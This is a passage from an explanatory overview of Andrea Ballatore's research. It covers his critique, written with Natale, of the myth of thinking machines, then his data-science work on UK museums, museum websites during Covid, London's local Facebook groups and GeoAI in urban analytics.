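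Natale and Ballatore had already accepted in 2017 that the cycle describes research funding well enough. They object that it treats doubt as arriving with the winters, when critics were attacking AI's basic assumptions in the early 1960s, a time of general optimism. In the two chapters, they describe the myth as a dialogue about whether it is possible to create a thinking machine. The question persists because nobody has settled it, and people who answer "no" help keep it in public view. Controversy and apparent failure are in this sense "functional" because they sustain the myth.

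Their main comparison is with parapsychology, the study of supposed paranormal phenomena. The sociologist David Hess found that its supporters and opponents are not simply enemies. Parapsychologists also present themselves as sceptics, about official science and about one another's claims, and the field depends on the argument continuing. Ballatore and Natale say that AI is a less problematic field with more impressive results. But this difference weakens the comparison more than they allow, because AI can also keep people interested by producing programs that work, while parapsychology has little except the argument.

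The English chapter adds the case of LaMDA, a Google program trained to hold conversations. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the company, said that it had become sentient, and Google rejected the claim. According to Ballatore and Natale, the dispute revived the myth but also started a useful discussion of how even experts can overrate a machine. The dispute is also a good example of a denial giving a claim more publicity. But a much larger surge of interest began that November, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, attributes that surge to the program itself, which anyone could try and get impressive results from without preparation.

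Both chapters also list five core beliefs behind the myth:

- thinking can be reduced to calculation with symbols;
- the human brain is equivalent to a computer;
- a thinking machine is feasible in the near future;
- computer scientists are heroes who are about to build it;
- computers will surpass people in every field and change all of society.

In the English version, Ballatore and Natale credit this list to *Imagining the thinking machine*, but the published article has only the three patterns. The list was already in the Italian chapter, where they drew it from histories of AI and from popular culture, so the magazine study is not direct evidence for it. The first belief may not be as central as they suggest, because the myth has flourished even though today's neural networks, which learn from examples, fit that belief much less well than the rule-based programs of the 1960s did.

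### Does controversy keep the myth alive?

Ballatore and Natale claim that the AI myth survived because of the controversies around it. This is much harder to show than that AI was always controversial, which is easy to accept, or that the controversies brought it attention, which is plausible. They don't say what evidence would count against their claim, and some of the evidence they report does count against it.

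The first AI winter is a problem for the claim that criticism sustains the myth. The heavy criticism of the 1970s should have helped the myth, yet by their own account scepticism led researchers to stop using the name "AI". They can reply that the idea came back stronger. But they explain the advances since the 2000s that revived the debate by citing more data, more computing power and better results, which would probably have renewed interest in AI with or without its critics.

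The Digital Earth is another awkward case. In Ballatore's account, that myth would have died quickly if a community of scientists had not kept updating it, and he gives its opponents no part in its survival. So a technological myth can apparently last for years without much controversy. In the same account, he argues that myths tend to fade as a technology becomes an ordinary part of life. In the 2023 chapter, however, everyday successes of weak AI feed the hope for strong AI. Both could be right, but then something about AI has to explain the difference. Perhaps each success with AI makes the larger goal look closer, while a working virtual globe is just a useful map.

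A better test would count enthusiastic and critical articles about AI and several other technologies each year, and check whether interest rises after disputes or after new results. If interest rose after new results but not after disputes, controversy would look like a side effect of interest. It would also count against the thesis if nearly everyone came to agree about whether machines can think and the myth persisted as before.

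In chess, for example, people largely stopped arguing about whether a computer could beat the world champion once one had. Rehak notes that the milestone for general AI then moved, and that by 2025 it was generating text. This fits Ballatore and Natale's view that people redefine the question as the technology changes. Such redefining also makes the thesis hard to refute, because people will nearly always disagree about some version of the question.

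### The forecast about strong AI

In both chapters, Ballatore and Natale call strong AI "technically remote" and, in the same sentence, say they are agnostic about it. The two statements are compatible if they are agnostic about whether strong AI is possible and are only judging how far away it is. In the English version, they went further and wrote that some of the wildest expectations, such as strong AI or sentient machines, were "still likely to be disappointed". They discuss LaMDA there but not ChatGPT, so they probably wrote the chapter before the end of 2022.

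By late 2026 this forecast looks poor, at least as far as capabilities are concerned, and "remote" was far too confident. General-purpose models write most of the code at some of the companies that make them, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. A model that can do both and also discuss a poem is not a specialised tool in the sense of weak AI. In 2025 Rehak still classed every existing system, including large language models, as "domain-specific", which is now difficult to defend. People can reasonably disagree about whether such models are intelligent in a human-like way, and none of these achievements shows whether a machine can be sentient.

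The historical thesis doesn't depend on the forecast. *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* printed the analogies, promises and objections, and what computers can do today doesn't change that. Under Mosco's definition, a living myth can also come true. The forecast rests on a different argument, in which Ballatore and Natale offer the long record of disappointed hopes as a corrective to the current enthusiasm for neural networks. They can fairly point out that earlier predictions failed, but by treating the present belief as probably false too, they drop the principle of symmetry and come close to using "myth" in its everyday sense.

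Natale and Ballatore take no position in the article or the two chapters on how governments should regulate AI, or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They touch on the idea that AI could be catastrophic when they group the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on the risks of superintelligent agents with Ray Kurzweil's prediction that intelligent machines will merge with humans. They call this thinking "Apocalyptic AI", a name they take from Robert Geraci. By their own rule, the label is a claim about where these ideas come from and why they appeal to people, not about whether Bostrom is right.

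Ballatore states his political view of technological myths most clearly in the Digital Earth article. He wrote that visions of the future are dangerous because of their unstated assumptions, not, as pessimists think, because they might come true. In his view, the worst risk is depoliticisation. People who present a technology as natural and inevitable can prevent democratic debate about whether and how to adopt it. This applies to AI as much as to Google's maps. His dismissal of the pessimists' fear is harder to apply to AI, because Bostrom worries precisely that someone might build superintelligent machines.

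## King's College London: museums, local Facebook groups and AI as a research tool (2021–2026)

While Ballatore was writing with Natale about AI as a myth, he was using machine learning, in which programs learn from examples, to fill the gaps in a database of museums. He has used AI as a practical tool in much of his work since 2021, when he left Birkbeck for the Department of Digital Humanities at King's College London.

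He was initially Lecturer in Social and Cultural Informatics at King's and is now Senior Lecturer in Cultural Data Science. An author's note from November 2023 gives the older title, and his speaker page for the 2025 London event of SMAU, an Italian technology fair, gives the newer one, so he was probably promoted in between.

Ballatore directs the department's Cultural Geo-Analytics Lab. Geography is relevant to the humanities because distance affects who visits museums, cinemas and theatres. According to King's College London's *Cultural Geo-Analytics Lab*, the group studies where people create and consume culture, why institutions are where they are, how audiences cluster and how online platforms affect all of this. It also wants to help policymakers make access to culture fairer. Its subjects include film, publishing and music. King's College London lists work by Ballatore on the centres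 and peripheries of Italian Futurism, online ratings of places and food delivery platforms during the pandemic. His research has received more than £1.2 million in competitive funding.

The lab's name comes from a term Ballatore introduced. In a conference talk, *An attempt at exhausting a place in Barcelona*, he used "cultural geo-analytics" for his approach to the digital traces people leave about a place. He asked whether such traces deserve the status of heritage or are mostly noise.

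### Counting every museum

The museum research began at Birkbeck in October 2016. The Mapping Museums project, led by the museum scholar Fiona Candlin, set out to record every museum open to the public in the UK at any time between 1960 and 2020. The database took four years to compile. *Mapping Museums 1960–2020* (Candlin, Larkin and colleagues, 2020), which Ballatore co-authored, reports on the data.

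Earlier surveys missed many museums because they mostly covered those in the official accreditation scheme. Since devolution in the 1990s, England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had also collected museum data separately. The Mapping Museums team merged the existing lists with historical records, then checked the entries through websites, phone calls and meetings with people from local history societies and tourist boards.

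They also had to decide what a museum is. As Candlin explains in *What is a Museum?*, the team tried existing definitions, lists of key characteristics and whether a place called itself a museum, but none of these fit the variety of museums they found. They settled on four conditions. A museum must have a permanent collection, display objects from it, open regularly to the public and have a threshold, which rules out a display case in a town hall. Zoos, libraries and online museums don't count. OpenStreetMap's volunteers had faced much the same problem with a house that had become a hotel, but a small team of experts could decide by hand whether each place was a museum.

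*A geography of UK museums* (Candlin and Ballatore, 2023) reports that 3,262 museums were open on 31 December 2017, of which 1,612 were unaccredited. Arts Council England and the Welsh Government used the new data to update their funding models well before anyone had explained the pattern.

Closures are harder to count because the team often knew only a range of dates. If a museum closed sometime between 1995 and 2005, they estimate the probability that it closed after 2000 and add that fraction to the total. Mapping Museums therefore gives 467 definite closures since 2000 but a best estimate of 534.

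### Where the museums are

For the map, Candlin and Ballatore left out 37 museums in the Isle of Man and the Channel Islands, which are not part of the UK. They divided the country into 2,999 hexagons of about 100 square kilometres and found no museum in 55 per cent of them. They then compared the numbers of museums and residents, first across the nine English regions and three smaller nations, then across 382 local authority districts. The table shows some of the regional results.

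| Museums per 100,000 residents, 2017 | All | Government | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 8.9 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| South West England | 7.5 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| Wales | 6.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| South East England | 5.3 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| North East England | 3.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| North West England | 3.3 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| London | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The average across the twelve areas is 5. The Royal Geographical Society's *Mapping museums* presents the maps as evidence of "huge geographical inequalities", but government museums are spread fairly evenly across England, which Candlin and Ballatore attribute to planning. Local authorities treat museums as a public service, like libraries, and from the late 1970s official advisers encouraged the national museums to open branches elsewhere. Independent museums, which include charities, National Trust properties and private collections, account for nearly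 all of the gap between the South West and the North West.

Candlin and Ballatore write that the North suffers from a "dramatic lack" of museums. This is true of the number of museums, but less clearly of what residents can visit. The North East has more large museums (those with 50,000 to a million visits a year) per head than any other area. London comes last in the table, yet the British Museum and Tate Modern together had more than 11.6 million visits in 2017. The UK's roughly 1,800 small museums would have had 9 million in total, even at a generous estimate of 5,000 each.

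The number of residents is also a poor guide to whom a museum serves. The City of London has the most museums per resident of any district, with 11 for about 8,700 people, and Shetland and Orkney also rank near the top because they attract tourists. Mapping Museums similarly warns that a museum's visitors may come from far outside its neighbourhood. The same post reports that neither closures nor growth matched local deprivation in any simple way. A follow-up by Ballatore, De Sabbata and colleagues, *Intersecting the location and the geodemographic context of museums* (2023), compared the museums with the social profile of the surrounding areas.

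Some of the museum sizes are estimates. The team had no visitor numbers for 45 per cent of museums, so they trained a random forest, a machine learning model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict these museums' size categories from details such as accreditation, governance, subject and country. The model was right 86 per cent of the time, which suggests that about 6 per cent of all museums were in the wrong category before the team checked the medium-sized ones by hand.

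An error of that size hardly changes the national picture, in which 57 per cent of museums are small, 27 per cent medium, 15 per cent large and 0.4 per cent "huge". It matters more when comparing groups of museums. The model learned that unaccredited independent museums tend to be small and used that pattern to fill in missing sizes, so its estimates aren't new evidence that these museums are small. Candlin and Ballatore also say the sizes follow a power law, with each category about half as common as the next smaller one. This fits the first three categories, but it would make about 6 per cent of museums huge, rather than 0.4 per cent.

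### Reading 3,295 websites during a pandemic

Covid-19 closed every museum in the UK, at least temporarily, and many people expected a wave of permanent closures. The museum agencies had little current data. From January 2021, Ballatore and several of his Birkbeck collaborators tried to track the whole sector using what museums wrote online.

Ballatore, Katerinchuk and colleagues (2023), in *Tracking museums' online responses to the Covid-19 pandemic*, started from the 3,344 museums that were open when the pandemic began. The earlier database lacked most of the museums' websites, so they first searched Google for variations on each museum's name and collected 198,134 addresses. Two museum specialists marked the results for 400 museums as right or wrong, and the team trained another random forest on these labels. The model used the page's Google rank and the similarity between the address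 and the museum's name, among other features. It found websites for 3,295 museums, and in tests about 95 per cent of the addresses it accepted were correct.

A program copied the pages of these sites every two weeks from March 2021 to May 2022. The team also collected 3.9 million tweets and 1.5 million Facebook posts going back to January 2019, to compare museums' behaviour before and during the pandemic.

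To make sense of so much text, the specialists read the websites of 62 museums and picked out 242 phrases, such as "closed until further notice", which they sorted into 22 indicators of what a museum was doing. A program then compared every phrase with every sentence on the museums' home pages by counting shared words and measuring semantic similarity, much as Ballatore had once done for map tags. A small neural network used these measurements to predict whether the sentence and the phrase had the same meaning.

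On 700 pairs the team had labelled by hand, the network was right about 80 per cent of the time. It missed about four in ten of the true matches, and about a quarter of the matches it accepted were wrong. Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, was right 78 per cent of the time, so the neural network added little. The team cut the original 22 indicators to six, partly by merging them. They dropped "closed permanently", which had only four training examples, so the automatic counts can't show how many museums closed for good.

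The website results also need careful reading. In May 2022, about a year after museums in England could reopen, about 60 per cent of websites still contained wording that the network classed as "closed currently", and about the same share had wording it classed as "open currently". Many sites had both. An open museum may close for the winter, and old notices stay on home pages. The social media posts give a better picture of events because each has a date. Mentions of closing and reopening in these posts peaked when the government changed its restrictions.

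Mapping Museums' *UK Museums in the Pandemic* reports that fewer museums closed permanently than in previous years, and that few of those closures were clearly related to Covid. But Ballatore and colleagues write that about 550 museums were still completely shut four months after restrictions eased. The research ended in September 2022, so these findings don't cover museums that ran out of money later.

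The project also found that most museums became less active on social media, although some posted more. This contradicted the popular story that museums had moved their work online. It also seems to conflict with the team's own graphs, in which mentions of online activities rose after March 2020. Both findings can be true if a minority of museums posted a great deal, or if museums wrote fewer posts but devoted more of them to virtual talks and tours.

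### London's Facebook groups

Ballatore and the media scholar Scott Rodgers also had no list to work from when they began studying Facebook groups. Facebook has no directory of groups by area, so nobody knew how many groups in London were named after a place. The researchers started with a smaller study of the people who run such groups. *Localizing Content Moderation* (Rodgers, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) draws on in-depth interviews with administrators and moderators from 16 of them. The researchers then tried to count the rest, with funding from Facebook Research.

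Rodgers, Ballatore and colleagues (2024) describe how they found London's local Facebook groups in *Facebook City*, the published dataset. They compiled 1,279 London place names, about half of them official boroughs and wards and the rest informal names, mostly from OpenStreetMap. Google searches for these names produced about 14,300 groups, but most were irrelevant, often because a town elsewhere had borrowed an English name. Two people sorted the results by hand and kept 1,398. When the researchers checked a sample of places in Facebook's search tool, they found that Google had missed many groups, so they searched Facebook for every name and added another 1,736, more than half of the final total of 3,134. Of these, 3,016 were active in September 2022, split almost equally between public and private.

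Using these data, Ballatore, Rodgers and colleagues found in *Facebook city* (2024) that the names mostly refer to the suburbs. Groups were more common and more active in less densely populated boroughs whose residents were older, less deprived and less likely to be immigrants, though this varied a lot by type of group. Ballatore and De Sabbata had found nearly the reverse for tweets in Los Angeles.

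Ballatore and colleagues conclude that the groups are a kind of communication infrastructure, used mainly for banal exchanges about places in the outer boroughs. The evidence for the location is strong, but the evidence that the exchanges are banal is weaker, because to protect privacy the researchers collected only public details, such as names, descriptions and numbers of members and posts, and did not read what members wrote. The comparison with census data is also limited, because London has only 33 local authorities, and a borough with an older population may have many groups whose members are mostly young.

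### Sorting walks and cities with AI

For Ordnance Survey, Britain's national mapping agency, Ballatore worked on how to describe and recommend walks. In *A classification of Ordnance Survey walking routes*, Ballatore, Cavazzi and Morley (2023) analysed about 4 million routes made by the public, adding information on the land and points of interest around each one. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar routes without predefined types. Experts responded well to the classification in a survey and a focus group, but this doesn't show that walkers would get better recommendations.

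GeoAI is the use of AI methods, especially machine learning, on geographic data. In *GeoAI in urban analytics*, an editorial for a special issue of a GIScience journal, De Sabbata, Ballatore and colleagues (2023) argue that its current methods are an evolution rather than a revolution, because geographers have been using clustering to sort neighbourhoods into social types since the 1970s. They also describe a 1984 dispute in which one geographer hoped that AI would spare researchers technical drudgery and another replied that geography's "own directions are murky enough".

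The articles in the issue apply newer methods to city data. De Sabbata and Liu classified neighbourhoods with a graph neural network, which treats each neighbourhood as a point linked to others, so that its type can depend partly on what surrounds it. Yu and Wang used GPS traces alone to work out how people were travelling. Rao and colleagues trained one network to generate journeys and another to distinguish them from real ones. Training against the second network makes the generated journeys more realistic, and researchers can share them with less risk to the privacy of real travellers.

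Other contributors tried to make AI models easier to understand. Law and colleagues studied a model that rates how green a street looks in a photograph. They added artificial trees to the picture until the rating went from low to high, to show viewers what the model responds to. In a user study, this helped people without technical training, even though the altered pictures were not very realistic.

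De Sabbata and colleagues see an opportunity to analyse more text, images and video about cities than anyone could read or watch. They hope this will bring together quantitative researchers and those who study how people experience a place. They also think that large general-purpose models are a step towards an artificial GIS analyst that anyone could ask for help in plain language.

The risks they name include social bias, environmental damage, deepfakes and tampering with training data. They also worry about models that nobody can explain, and want geographers to build ideas such as place and scale into AI instead of just feeding it coordinates. The editorial has no experiments of its own and does not rank the risks.

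De Sabbata, Ballatore and their co-authors treat AI as a method in this editorial, so they ask whether it works, whom it might harm and whether people can check its results. In their chapter on the AI myth from the same year, Ballatore and Natale asked why people believe in thinking machines. The editorial's opening places it at the peak of an AI "spring", although Ballatore and Natale had criticised that seasonal way of telling AI's history.

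The editorial's 2023 judgement that language models were unreliable, especially about space, needs fresh tests. In April 2026 the Humanistic GIS Laboratory in Seattle asked GPT-5.5 Thinking to draw the city's neighbourhoods from memory, and most of the shapes missed the real ones, though OpenAI has since released stronger models. But GDS Glasgow's *Summer Newsletter* (2026) describes a study of London Airbnb listings in which the numbers a language model uses to represent text had some spatial structure. With a small added component, the researchers could roughly locate a listing even after removing the place names. A model that draws a bad map may therefore still encode roughly where places are.
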